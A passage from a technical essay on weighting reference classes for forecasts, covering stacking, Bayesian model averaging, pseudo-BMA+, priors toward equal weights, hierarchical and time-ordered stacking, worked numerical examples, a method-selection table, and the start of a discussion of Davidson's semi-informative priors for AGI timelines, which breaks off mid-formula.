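At 60 questions, the forecasts are close to the true rates because A's weight of 65% happens to be near the best value, about 60%. Pseudo-BMA+ never scores a blend, so it can't optimize the weight, which moves away from that value with more questions. By 2,000 questions, it forecasts 10% for a group in which the event happens 20% of the time, as BMA does by 600.

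## How stacking chooses the weights of the best blend

BMA and both versions of pseudo-BMA score each class separately and turn the scores into weights, so they never check how well a blend of the classes would have forecast. Stacking scores the blend itself. It picks the weights whose mixture has the highest total log score on the past cases:

choose w₁, …, w_K to maximise Σᵢ ln( Σₖ wₖ × p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, k) )

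The weights can't be negative and must sum to one. The last factor is the leave-one-out probability that class k gave to the outcome of case i. For a class with a fixed base rate, this probability is its ordinary forecast.

BMA multiplies each class's probabilities over all the cases and then averages those products over the classes, while stacking averages the classes' probabilities for each case and then multiplies those averages over the cases.

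The order of averaging and multiplying matters even with two cases. In the earlier example, the two classes forecast 0.2 and 0.6 both times, and the event happened only the first time. The classes gave this record probabilities of 0.16 and 0.24, so no weighted average of those probabilities can exceed 0.24. But the mixture with a quarter of its weight on the first class forecasts 0.5 each time, which gives the record a probability of 0.25. A blend can therefore score higher than every class under stacking's objective, but never under BMA's.

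### Finding the weights in a spreadsheet

With two classes, trial and error is enough. A forecaster can compute the total score for weights of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and keep the weight with the best score.

The best weights can still be found for longer lists because the total score is a concave function of the weights, as Geweke and Amisano (2009) note in *Optimal Prediction Pools*. For each case, the mixture's probability is a weighted sum, the logarithm of a weighted sum is concave in the weights, and a sum of concave functions is concave. So if no small change in the weights raises the score, no large change will either.

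A simple rule climbs to the top:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. For each case, work out each class's share of the probability that the mixture gave to the actual outcome. Class k's share is wₖ times its own probability, divided by the mixture's probability.
3. Average each class's shares over all the cases, and use these averages as the new weights.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

This is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, and no round can lower the total score. In the discussion of *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions (with Discussion)*, the statistician Merlise Clyde points out that the algorithm's weights are automatically non-negative and sum to one.

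Step 2 is the same calculation BMA uses to update its weights after one case. BMA carries the new weights forward to the next case, so its updates compound, whereas the stacking rule applies the same starting weights to every case and averages the results.

The rule also provides a test for adding a class. For each case, we divide the probability that the new class gave to the outcome by the probability that the current mixture gave to it. If these ratios average more than 1, giving the new class some weight will raise the score. Otherwise its best weight is zero.

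### The 60-question example

Suppose we start with half the weight on each class. In the first group, A forecast 10% and B forecast 30%, so A's share for events is 0.1/0.4, or 25%. A's share is 56% for non-events in that group, 71% for events in the second group and 38% for non-events there. The average over all 60 questions is 50.8%, which becomes A's new weight. A's weight rises slowly, to 56% after ten rounds and 60% after fifty, but a spreadsheet can run the rounds instantly.

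| Method | Weight on A | Forecast, group 1 | Forecast, group 2 | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0 | 30% | 20% | −39.11 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 20% | 35% | −35.36 |
| Stacking | 0.60 | 18% | 38% | −35.27 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 0.65 | 17% | 40% | −35.30 |
| BMA | 0.88 | 12% | 46% | −36.13 |
| A alone | 1 | 10% | 50% | −37.14 |
| Observed rates | | 20% | 40% | −35.20 |

Stacking gives a weight of 60%, between the one-half that fits the first group and the two-thirds that fits the second, and its mixture scores almost as well as the observed rates. Because stacking fits its weight to these same questions, it must have the best score of any mixture in the table. Its lead of 0.09 over equal weights is far too small to show that 60% is really better than 50%.

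B gets 40% of the weight despite scoring two points worse than A, because it offsets A's errors. If we start with A alone, the average ratio of B's probability to A's is 1.17. B therefore passes the test for adding a class, and moving some weight to it improves the forecasts.

With 600 questions in the same proportions, the total score is ten times as large at every weight, so it still peaks at 60%. More data make stacking's estimate of the best blend more precise, but they shift BMA's weight toward the best single class.

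### From averaging predictions to averaging distributions

Yao and colleagues credit stacking to David Wolpert, who proposed it in 1992, and Leo Breiman, who in 1996 studied how to constrain the weights. Early versions combined point predictions, such as a single estimate of a project's cost, and chose the weights that minimised the squared error. Bertrand Clarke compared stacking with BMA in 2003, and stacking typically had a lower squared error.

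Smyth and Wolpert applied stacking to whole probability distributions in 1998, and Geweke and Amisano later used the log score to combine economic forecasts over time. In 2018, Yao, Vehtari, Simpson and Gelman published a general version for Bayesian models. It works with any proper score and uses the importance-sampling shortcut to avoid refitting every model for every case.

The choice of score doesn't always matter much. If we minimise squared error on the 60 questions instead of maximising the log score, A's weight is 62% rather than 60%. The weights can differ more for rare events, where the log score is more sensitive.

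### Stacking as a Bayesian decision

Stacking doesn't use Bayes' rule to set the weights, so some statisticians have asked whether it is Bayesian. One answer is that choosing the weights is a decision, and a Bayesian makes decisions by maximizing expected utility. Here the utility is the log score on the next case. The forecaster can't calculate its expected value without a true model, so stacking estimates it with the average leave-one-out log score on the cases already seen.

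Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, prove that this substitution works in the long run. For any given weights, the gap between the average leave-one-out score and the expected score shrinks to zero as the number of cases grows. Stacking is then asymptotically the Bayes decision. For the log score, their proof relies on these conditions:

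- The cases are independent once we know their recorded features, and both those features and the models' parameters stay within bounded ranges.
- The models' probabilities vary smoothly with the features and with the outcome.
- The models' log scores have limits that depend only on the outcome, and those limits are not too extreme on average.

A class that forecasts zero for a possible event breaks the last condition, which is another reason to smooth small counts.

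Le and Clarke apply the result to M-complete problems, but they define the term differently from Bernardo and Smith. They call a problem M-complete if a true model exists, even if nobody can write it down, and M-open only if it makes no sense to speak of a true model. In such an M-open problem, the theorem has no expected score for the average to approach. Most forecasts from reference classes would count as M-complete by this definition, as long as one thinks that projects have some stable chance of failing, or bears of attacking.

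The theorem doesn't directly cover data from a process outside the list of models, because its expected score comes from a distribution that averages over the listed models. A simpler argument covers such data when the reference classes have fixed forecasts. If the cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, then by the law of large numbers a mixture's average score approaches its expected score, whatever process produces the outcomes.

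It therefore matters whether future cases will resemble past ones. In their reply to the discussants, Yao and colleagues suggest correcting for a known difference by giving more weight to cases that will be more common in future. For instance, if three-quarters of future questions will be like our second group, we can count each question in that group three times as much as one in the first. A's weight then rises from 60% to 63%.

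### Experiments with artificial data

In the simplest experiment by Yao and colleagues, the data come from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1. The eight candidate models share that standard deviation but have whole-number means from 1 to 8, so none is true. As the sample grows, BMA puts all its weight on the model with mean 3, while stacking mostly blends the models with means 3 and 4. Stacking predicted new data better than BMA at every sample size tested, from 3 to 200, except the smallest.

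A blend with about 60% on the model centred at 3 and 40% on the one centred at 4 has a KL divergence of about 0.01 from the truth, compared with 0.08 for the closest single model. The blend is still slightly too wide, because averaging two distributions with different centres adds to the spread. Robert Winkler and co-authors point out in the discussion that averaging the two models' quantiles, such as their medians and 90th percentiles, would reproduce the true distribution exactly.

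This experiment also shows why it helps to stack distributions instead of point predictions. Many blends have the right mean of 3.4, so stacking point predictions can't tell them apart. One of these blends puts 66% on the model centred at 1 and 34% on the one centred at 8, which would be a terrible forecast because it has two separate peaks and very little probability near 3.4.

#### Duplicated models

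Yao and colleagues then kept adding copies of the model centred at 4, using samples of 15 observations. Each copy gave that model another share of BMA's prior weight, and BMA's predictions got worse. Stacking's predictions stayed essentially the same, because adding a copy doesn't create any new blends.

If someone lists class B ten times in our 60-question example, perhaps under slightly different names, and all eleven entries get equal prior weights, A's BMA weight falls from 88% to 42%. Under stacking, A's weight stays at 60% and the weights on the copies of B add up to 40%. The data can't determine how that 40% is split among the copies, but the split doesn't affect the forecast.

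With stacking, a forecaster can't give a favourite reference class more weight just by listing it in many forms. This is an advantage because it is easy to think of several versions of the same class, such as large public projects, large government projects and public projects over a certain budget.

#### Regressions with and without the true model

Yao and colleagues' earlier regression experiment was M-open, with each of 15 models including only one of the 15 relevant variables. Stacking predicted better there than the other methods, including BMA, pseudo-BMA+ and choosing a single model, even in small samples.

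In the M-closed version, the first model used one variable, the second used two, and so on up to the true model, which used all 15. With large samples, nearly every other method put all its weight on the true model. BMA did not, even though this setting should have suited it best, because the vague priors on the variables' effects penalised the larger models. Stacking had problems when samples were extremely small.

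#### An objection to the log score

Peter Grünwald and Rianne de Heide, who also contributed to the discussion, found a case in which stacking's average predictions were misleading. In their simulation, about half the data points were exactly zero and the rest were noise around zero, so the right curve was a flat line. With 30 polynomial models and 50 data points, the stacked curve wiggled around the flat line, though less than BMA's did. Stacking needed about 80 points to do roughly as well as their preferred method, while BMA needed 120.

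A distribution can earn a good log score by getting the spread of outcomes roughly right while its average is wrong. Their example may exaggerate the problem, since they kept only the simulated datasets on which the software's diagnostics raised no warning, which they acknowledge could bias the result. The problem is also less of a concern for yes-or-no events, because the forecast is a single probability, which must be close to the true one to earn a nearly perfect expected log score. Someone stacking distributions over costs or dates should check the mixture's average as well as its score.

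### Candidate models written by a language model

In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared BMA and stacking on models written by a language model. They used Large Language Bayes, a method in which the language model reads a description of a problem and writes many small statistical programs, each a candidate model. The method then fits the programs to data and averages them with BMA.

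The three tasks were to predict the expected yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfires. For each task, Qwen2.5 Coder 32B, a fairly small language model, wrote 250 programs. Bhide and colleagues removed duplicates and programs that didn't run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested the averages on 10 others.

| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | BMA's test score | Stacking's test score |
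|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricanes | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfires | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA gave one program at least 99.8% of the weight every time, as we would expect when no model is true. Stacking spread the weight over two or three programs but predicted no better overall. It did slightly worse than BMA on hurricanes, slightly better on wildfires and the same on floods.

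Stacking weights describe the best blend, and blending two programs with nearly the same forecasts gives a forecast no more uncertain than either program's. This may have happened with floods, where moving 41% of the weight to a second program left the test score unchanged to three decimal places. The weights alone are therefore weak support for Bhide and colleagues' view that the wider spread better represents uncertainty about the models.

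The study is also a weak test of stacking. Twenty counties is a small sample for choosing among dozens or hundreds of programs, and ten are too few to detect a small improvement. Bhide and colleagues also modified the stacking objective by approximating the leave-one-out probabilities with a lower bound and adding a penalty for moving away from BMA's weights. The very low scores on floods and wildfires suggest that the heavily weighted programs all gave some counties' losses almost no probability. No choice of weights can correct a mistake that every program on the list makes.

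### What a stacking weight means

A stacking weight of 60% on class A means that A made up 60% of the blend of A and B that best predicted the past cases, not that A has a 60% chance of being right.

Yao interprets a class's stacking weight as roughly the share of cases in which it gave the actual outcome the highest probability, provided the best class for each case usually beats the others by a wide margin. In our example, A beat B on 36 of the 60 questions, or 60%, which matches its stacking weight. This match is partly luck because the margins are small. If an event happens 20% of the time and two classes always forecast 5% and 50%, the lower forecast does better in 80% of cases, but its stacking weight is only 67%.

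The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how much stacking can gain over the best single class. Let ρ be the largest share of cases in which any one class does best, L a margin in log score, and ε the share of cases in which the best class leads by less than L. With K classes, the average gain per case is at least

L × (1 − ρ) × (1 − ε) − ln K

Suppose each of two classes is best in half of the cases and always leads by at least 3 points. Stacking then gains at least 3 × 0.5 − 0.69, or 0.81 points per case. If the lead is only 1 point, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee a gain. Our 60 questions are in the second situation, and stacking gains only 0.03 points per question over A. So stacking helps most when the classes have different strengths and the differences are large.

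#### A weight of zero

Stacking can give no weight to the best class on the list. Suppose we add to our example a class C that forecasts 21% in the first group and 30% in the second. Its total log score is −35.89, clearly better than A's or B's.

| Classes on the list | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | | −35.27 |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | −35.27 |
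| A and C | 0.36 | | 0.64 | −35.34 |
| B and C | | 0 | 1 | −35.89 |

With all three classes included, C gets zero weight, because A and B make a slightly better blend without it. If we remove B, C gets most of the weight. If we remove A instead, B loses all its weight, since it was useful only for offsetting A's errors. Geweke and Amisano proved that a model with positive weight in the best mixture may have zero weight once other models are removed.

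The journal version, *Optimal prediction pools* (2011), combined six models of daily returns on the S&P 500 share index. Some models that were clearly inferior by the usual scores still got positive weights.

Yao and colleagues found something similar in data on 3,020 households in Bangladesh whose wells contained arsenic. The models predicted whether each household would switch to a safe well. Most of the weight went to a flexible model that let the effects of arsenic level and distance to a safe well follow curves. The simplest model got 9%, even though it was a special case of the flexible one. The flexible model predicted an implausible dip in switching among households very close to a safe well, and the blend made that dip shallower.

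Stacking weights are therefore a poor way to rank classes. A forecaster who needs to pick one should compare the classes' separate scores. Dropping a class with zero weight doesn't change the current mixture, but the class may still be informative and should be reconsidered when the list changes.

### Forecasts outside the range of the classes

A mixture's probability for an event always lies between the lowest and highest probabilities from its classes. Alfred must have paid at the rodeo, but no mixture of his three classes can put the probability above 90%. Being a Scout and being a Canadian are two separate pieces of evidence that he paid, and averaging can't add them together.

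Clyde makes the same point with the eight normal models. If the true mean were 42 instead of 3.4, BMA would choose the model centred at 8, and stacking could do no better. Both methods' predictions would be very far from the truth, and nobody could tell from either set of weights. In their reply, Yao and colleagues agree that stacking can't beat the best weighted average of the models on the list.

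Le and Clarke show how requiring the weights to sum to one can spoil point predictions. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two unrelated effects, and each of two models captures one of them. If each model gets a weight of one half, the combined prediction includes only half of each effect. Giving each model a weight of one solves the problem. This doesn't work for yes-or-no forecasts, because two forecasts of 60% would then give a probability of 120%.

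Even when the truth lies within the range, averaging can make forecasts underconfident. Winkler and co-authors cite proofs that if several different forecasts are each calibrated, their weighted average can't be. Its probabilities are typically too close to the middle.

The usual remedy is to improve the list of models. A forecaster who thinks two features each raise the risk can add a model that combines them, such as a regression on both, and stack it with the simpler classes. Comparing the mixture's forecasts with how often the event happened will also show whether they are consistently too high or too low.

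### Weights that depend on the kind of case

Ordinary stacking uses the same weights for every case, although one class may be a better guide to some cases than to others. In our example, separate weights for the two groups would match both observed rates exactly. But the total log score would rise by only 0.07, far less than the one-point penalty for a second estimated weight under Akaike's criterion.

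Yao, Pirš and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise between one set of weights and a separate set for each kind of case in *Bayesian hierarchical stacking*. They express each kind's weights as log odds between the classes and assume that these log odds are normally distributed around a common average. The data determine how wide that distribution is. If it is very narrow, every kind of case gets the same weights, as in ordinary stacking, and if it is very wide, each kind gets its own. In between, the weights for a kind with few cases stay close to the average, while those for a kind with many cases can move further away.

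Letting the weights vary by project type suits a forecaster with several hundred resolved projects of different types. A class of past software projects might deserve most of the weight when forecasting a new tax database but very little when forecasting a bridge, and a single set of weights would have to be a compromise between the two.

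## Setting weights when few past cases are resolved

With only 10 or 20 scoring cases, stacking weights depend heavily on luck. We can see how heavily by resampling the 60-question example: draw questions at random with replacement, half from each group, and find the stacking weight again for each sample. The forecasts are fixed, so only the number of events in each group matters, and we can calculate the spread without simulation. (The last row uses a normal approximation.)

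| Questions drawn | Chance that A gets all the weight | Chance that B gets all the weight | Middle 90% of weights on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 15% | 0 to 1 |
| 20 | 18% | 8% | 0 to 1 |
| 60 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.23 to 0.96 |
| 600 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.48 to 0.71 |

With 10 questions, stacking puts all the weight on a single class in 40% of samples, although the best weight is about 60%. A single outcome can cause this. If the event happens for one of the five questions in the first group and two of the five in the second, A's weight is 60%. If it happens for none in the first group and still two in the second, A's weight is 100%.

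An error in the weight causes a smaller error in the forecast. If A's weight is off by 20 percentage points, the forecast moves by 4 points in the first group and 6 in the second. The gain from finding the best weight is also small, and a forecaster can get most of it without estimating the weight.

### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have combined forecasts since the 1960s, and they keep finding that a plain average is hard to beat. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) quotes Stock and Watson's 2004 description of this puzzle: "simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods".

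The main explanation is estimation error. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, give a formula from Claeskens and co-authors for two forecasts. Estimating the weight adds this much to the variance of the combined forecast:

variance of the estimated weight × variance of the difference between the two forecasts

Equal weights avoid estimation error, but they may be wrong. In 2009, Smith and Wallis studied the case where equal weights are exactly right. Estimating the weights can then only make forecasts less accurate, and they concluded that this small effect explains the forecast combination puzzle, the finding that equal weights often outperform estimated ones.

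Suppose the observed rates of 20% and 40% in our example are the true ones. Equal weights then score 0.0016 points worse per new question than the best weight. In large samples, estimating one weight worsens the score by about 0.5/n points per new question on average, where n is the number of scoring cases. Equal weights therefore do better on average than stacking when there are fewer than about 310 scoring cases. This break-even point depends on how unequal the best weights are. If the true rates were 14% and 44%, which would make A's best weight 80%, it would be roughly 35 scoring cases.

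Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts* that in large samples, nearly all the variability in a combination's performance comes from estimating the models, and almost none from estimating the weights. This is because the score is nearly flat around the best weight, so a small error in the weight barely changes the score. I think noisy weights can still be the main problem when few cases are resolved. The error in the weight is small with thousands of daily stock returns, but with 20 cases it can be as large as the weight itself.

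Differences in performance between estimated and equal weights are also hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Frazier, Covey and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations in which the best weight on one model was 25%. At every sample size below 1,000, a standard test had less than a 50% chance of finding that estimated weights were better than equal ones. Some published studies that found no difference may therefore have missed small gains. The paper proposes fitting the models and the weights together in one step, but this rarely suits reference classes, because each class's base rate comes from its own members.

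Recent work has mostly focused on predicting when equal weights will perform best. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, give the exact condition for point forecasts judged by squared error. Equal weights are best if and only if the variance of a forecast's error plus its covariances with all the other forecasts' errors comes to the same total for every forecast.

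Equal weights can easily stop being the best choice when reference classes overlap. Suppose three classes have errors of the same size, but two are near-copies whose errors have a correlation of 0.9, while the third's errors are uncorrelated with either. Adding up each class's error correlations, including its correlation of 1 with itself, gives totals of 1.9, 1.9 and 1, and the best weights are about 26%, 26% and 49%. A forecaster who plans to use equal weights should merge near-copies first.

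Feng and colleagues blend equal and estimated weights, giving a share λ to equal weights and 1 − λ to estimated ones, and choose λ from the data. They tested this by forecasting US stock returns from 13 predictors over 1996–2019. For one-month forecasts, λ was usually close to 1. The blend had up to 5.41% less squared error than the historical average, while equal weights alone and estimated weights alone each did worse than that average. For one- and two-year forecasts, estimated weights did best. The gains shrank when they extended the data to 2024.

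*The Simulacrum* (2026) compares equal weights with a neural network that learned to combine two standard kinds of time-series model. The network beat equal weights in about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset, so even a sophisticated method did little better than a simple average.

### A prior that pulls the weights toward equality

There are many options between equal weights and unrestricted stacking. The simplest is to put a prior on the weights. A Dirichlet prior is the extension of the beta distribution to several numbers that sum to one. If it has the same parameter λ for every class, with λ above 1, it favours equal weights, and the stacking problem becomes:

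choose w₁, …, w_K to maximise (total log score of the mixture) + (λ − 1) × Σₖ ln wₖ

The second term goes to minus infinity as any weight approaches zero, so no class can lose all its weight.

This needs only one change to the spreadsheet method for stacking. In each round, we add up each class's shares over the n cases, add λ − 1 to each class's sum, and divide by n + K(λ − 1). The prior therefore has the same effect as giving each class λ − 1 imaginary cases credited entirely to it.

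In the unlucky sample of ten questions, with no events in the first group and two in the second, A's shares sum to 5.39 if we start from equal weights. With λ = 2, we add 1 to this sum and divide by 12 instead of 10, which gives A a weight of 53%. Repeating this until the weights stop changing gives A 64%, compared with 100% under plain stacking. With all 60 questions, the same prior only lowers A's weight from 60% to 57%, because two imaginary cases matter much less beside 60 real ones.

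Another way to avoid extreme weights is to average over all possible weights, in proportion to the probability each gives to the record, instead of picking the best one. Even with a flat prior, this gives A a weight of 62% in the unlucky sample and 58% with all 60 questions. The Python package *BayesBlend* (Haines and Goold, 2024) can do both this and ordinary stacking.

The weights can also be pulled toward unequal values. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, penalise departures from any chosen set of prior weights. One of their penalties has the same form as the Dirichlet term, but multiplies each ln wₖ by that class's prior weight. A forecaster could base the prior weights on scores out of ten for how close an analogy each class is, like those Steinhardt gave the classes for *Will*. The few resolved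 cases would then adjust those weights.

### Pulling toward BMA weights

Bhide and colleagues' version of stacking has a penalty for moving away from BMA's weights, although in their tests it predicted no better than BMA overall. One way to measure the distance is the KL divergence between the two sets of weights:

penalty = Σₖ wₖ ln(wₖ / BMA weight on class k)

We subtract this from the mixture's total log score and maximise the result. Multiplying the penalty by a larger number strengthens the pull.

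Pulling the weights toward BMA's makes sense if BMA's weights are a good starting point, for instance because one class may be close to the truth. Otherwise, BMA's weights are a noisy and often extreme target. With all 60 questions, BMA gives class A a weight of 88%, so the penalty raises A's weight from 60% to 66%, farther from both the best weight and an equal weighting.

| Method | Weight on A, unlucky sample of 10 | Weight on A, all 60 questions |
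|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 100% | 60% |
| Stacking with a penalty toward BMA | 91% | 66% |
| BMA | 84% | 88% |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 77% | 65% |
| Divergence-based weighting | 74% | 58% |
| Stacking with a Dirichlet prior, λ = 2 | 64% | 57% |
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% |

### Divergence-based weighting and pseudo-BMA+

The divergence-based weights in the table come from a method that Vassend designed partly for small samples. It has three steps:

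1. Fit every model to all the cases, and estimate its optimism, which is how much better it scores on those cases than it would on new ones.
2. Give each model a prior weight proportional to exp(−optimism), so that models that overfit start with less.
3. Choose the weights that maximise the mixture's total log score on the cases, minus the KL divergence of the weights from the prior weights.

Vassend tested this method on 12 public datasets, combining six machine-learning models such as random forests and logistic regression, and it had the best score on nine. The table shows average log scores on held-out cases for the two smallest datasets and the largest. The middle column is for weights proportional to the exponential of a cross-validated score, much like pseudo-BMA.

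| Dataset | Cases | Divergence-based | Exponentiated scores | Stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cervical cancer | 65 | −0.270 | −0.272 | −0.287 |
| Fertility | 99 | −0.275 | −0.283 | −0.286 |
| Income | 30,161 | −0.326 | −0.345 | −0.321 |

Stacking did worst on the small datasets and best on the large one. In a separate simulation, the divergence-based weights also varied less from sample to sample than the weights from either of the other methods, at every sample size.

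These results may not carry over fully to reference classes. A class's fixed base rate is not fitted to the scoring cases, so its optimism is zero and all classes get the same prior weight. The method then only pulls the weights gently toward equality, much as the Dirichlet prior does. When Vassend replaced the optimism-based prior weights with equal ones in an experiment with fitted models, the predictions got much worse, so the penalty on overfitting probably explains much of the method's advantage.

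Pseudo-BMA+ is a reasonable cautious default because it needs no choice of prior, and its averaging over reweighted data keeps a short run of lucky predictions from determining the weights. The evidence that it beats stacking in small samples is mixed. When Vassend reran Yao and colleagues' experiment with 15 one-variable models, pseudo-BMA+ predicted better than stacking with fewer than about 100 cases, but it had not done so in the original. Vassend could not explain the difference. With many cases, stacking predicted better in both versions.

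### Borrowing weights from related questions

A forecaster with few resolved cases on one topic may have many on others. Petropoulos, Spiliotis and Panagiotelis (2021), in *Model combinations through revised base-rates*, use a large collection of other time series to learn how far to trust a model that looks best on a short record. The procedure treats the models themselves as having base rates:

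1. For each series in the collection, note which model looks best on the earlier data.
2. Note which model then forecasts the held-out later data best.
3. Count how often each pair of answers occurs.
4. For the new series, find the model that looks best so far, and look only at the past series where that model looked best.
5. Weight each model by the share of those series in which it went on to forecast best.

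For reference classes, the collection could be past sets of forecasting questions on different topics. Suppose class A led on the first 20 questions in 60 of those sets, and did better on the remaining questions in 39 of the 60. If A leads on the first 20 questions of a new set, it gets 39/60, or 65%, of the weight. If early leads had been pure luck and the classes were equally good, A would have done better on the remaining questions in about half of the 60 sets, and the classes would have received nearly equal weights.

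Petropoulos and colleagues built their counts from 95,434 yearly, quarterly and monthly series used in forecasting competitions, and report that their weights beat standard statistical benchmarks. Their candidates were all exponential smoothing models, which can forecast any series. Reference classes are harder to reuse, because a class of software projects is little help in forecasting elections. More general kinds of class, such as "the narrowest class with at least 20 members", may transfer better. Each weight is also the chance that a model is the best single one, and these chances need not be the best weights for a blend.

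### Different weights for different types of case

Bayesian hierarchical stacking, which pulls each type's weights toward a common average, borrows strength within one set of cases. For two classes, Yao and colleagues give this approximation for the log odds of a type's weights:

log odds for a type ≈ (own estimate / s² + common average / σ²) / (1/s² + 1/σ²)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate from that type's cases alone, and σ is how much the log odds vary between types.

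Suppose software projects alone give log odds of 2 in favour of class A, which is a weight of 88%. The common average is 0, which means equal weights, and σ is 0.5. If there are few software projects and s is 1, the combined log odds are 2/(1 + 4) = 0.4, a weight of 60%. With 16 times as many projects, s falls to 0.25, the combined log odds rise to 32/(16 + 4) = 1.6, and the weight rises to 83%.

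Letting the weights vary by question type takes more data than ordinary stacking. In our example, 30 questions of one type leave a standard error of about 0.3 to 0.4 on that type's weight, and reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 270 to 400 questions. Pooling reduces the number needed, but the forecaster still needs enough cases overall to estimate how much the types differ. As a rough guide, a forecaster might want several hundred cases, with a few dozen in each main type, and a reason, decided in advance, to expect the classes to have different strengths. With fewer cases, the estimated differences between types will mostly reflect the prior.

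Yao and colleagues tested hierarchical stacking on polls for the 2016 US presidential election, with eight forecasting models, 50 states and 40 weeks of data. Each week, they set the weights using the previous four weeks of polls and scored the forecasts on the next week's polls. Hierarchical stacking had the best average log score, followed by ordinary stacking, separate stacking for each state, and picking a single model. It did about as well as ordinary stacking in states with few polls, and better elsewhere. It also predicted best in their data on wells in Bangladesh, with training samples ranging from 100 to 1,200 households. Fully separate weights did especially badly in small samples there.

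A more recent application used a sample closer in size to what a well-supplied forecaster might have. In *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking*, Lamirel, Moya and colleagues (2026) combined three models that predict a star's mass and radius from features such as its temperature and brightness. They held out 20% of their 488 stars for testing. The average error was 3.5% for mass and 2.1% for radius, lower than with established formulas. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the weights, so it mainly shows that the method can work with about 390 training cases.

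### Cases that come in time order

If the world is changing, leave-one-out prediction can flatter a class by using later cases to forecast earlier ones. A class of solar projects that includes the 2020s, for example, "predicts" the costs of 2010 with knowledge that nobody had then. The fix is to score each class only on forecasts that use earlier data. At time t, we choose the weights that maximise

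Σ ln( Σₖ wₖ × p(yₛ | y₁, …, yₛ₋₁, k) ), summed over the cases s before t

Presicce and Banerjee (2026) use this approach for satellite data in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation*. They solve the problem again at each time step, so the weights change as the record grows.

The forecaster can also make recent cases count for more. Yao and colleagues suggest multiplying each case's log score by 1 + γ − (1 − t/T)², where t is the time of the case, T is the present and γ is a positive number. With γ = 0.25, a case from the start of the record counts a fifth as much as one from today, and a case from halfway through counts 80% as much. If 60 questions are spread evenly over time, the resulting weights are about as noisy as they would be with 54 equally weighted questions. Using only a short window of recent cases loses much more information. *Bayesian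 Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering* (2025) includes a version of BMA that uses only the last 24 months, which would leave most forecasters of rare events with almost no cases to score.

A forecast of whether an event will happen within ten years can't be scored until the event happens or the ten years are up. Scoring only the forecasts whose events happen early would make high forecasts look more accurate than they are, so it is safer to include a batch of forecasts only once the whole period has passed.

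The first reported outcome may also be wrong. Kim and colleagues studied forecasts of electricity demand in seven European zones, where grid operators publish a provisional figure quickly and a settled one months later. Their method improved forecasts of the settled figure in only four zones when it learned from provisional figures, but in all seven when it learned from settled figures, even with a 30-day delay. A forecaster who scores reference classes on whether projects succeeded may likewise do better to wait for an audit than to rely on a press release.

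### Choosing a method

The case counts in this table are rough judgements based on the examples above, and they assume the cases are fairly independent. "Forecasts vary" means that the gaps between the classes' forecasts differ from case to case, which stacking needs to tell three or more classes apart.

| Scoring cases | Could one class be true? | Do forecasts vary across cases? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
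| Fewer than 10 | No | Either | Equal weights after merging near-copies, or weights based on judgement |
| Any number | Yes | Either | BMA, with carefully chosen priors |
| 10 to 100 | No | No | Equal weights, or weights borrowed from related questions |
| 10 to 100 | No | Yes | Pseudo-BMA+, or stacking with a prior toward equal weights |
| More than 100 | No | No | Stacking with a prior toward equal weights, which settles what the data can't |
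| 100 to several hundred | No | Yes | Stacking, with a weak prior |
| Several hundred or more, with dozens of each type | No | Yes, and different classes do best on different types | Hierarchical stacking |

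## Weighting reference classes for AI timelines

Forecasters of advanced AI can choose from several reference classes, but they have no past arrivals of such AI to score them against. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, addresses this with a form of Bayesian model averaging. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

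Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth founded the field of AI. Each year this person learns only how much effort went into AI research and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036. The person has no evidence about how AI systems work or how capable they are, so the estimate has to rest on base rates and the length of the search so far.

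### From Laplace's rule to a first-trial probability

The simplest answer is Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success and puts a flat prior on that chance. After 64 years of failure, it gives AGI a 1 in 66 chance of arriving in 2021 and a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. But it also implies that the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research rarely succeeds that fast, so the rule starts out far too optimistic, and it is still too optimistic after 64 failures.

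Davidson therefore keeps the beta distribution but chooses its mean, the first-trial probability, which is the chance of success in the first year. A second number, the virtual successes, controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is

1 / (N + n/v)

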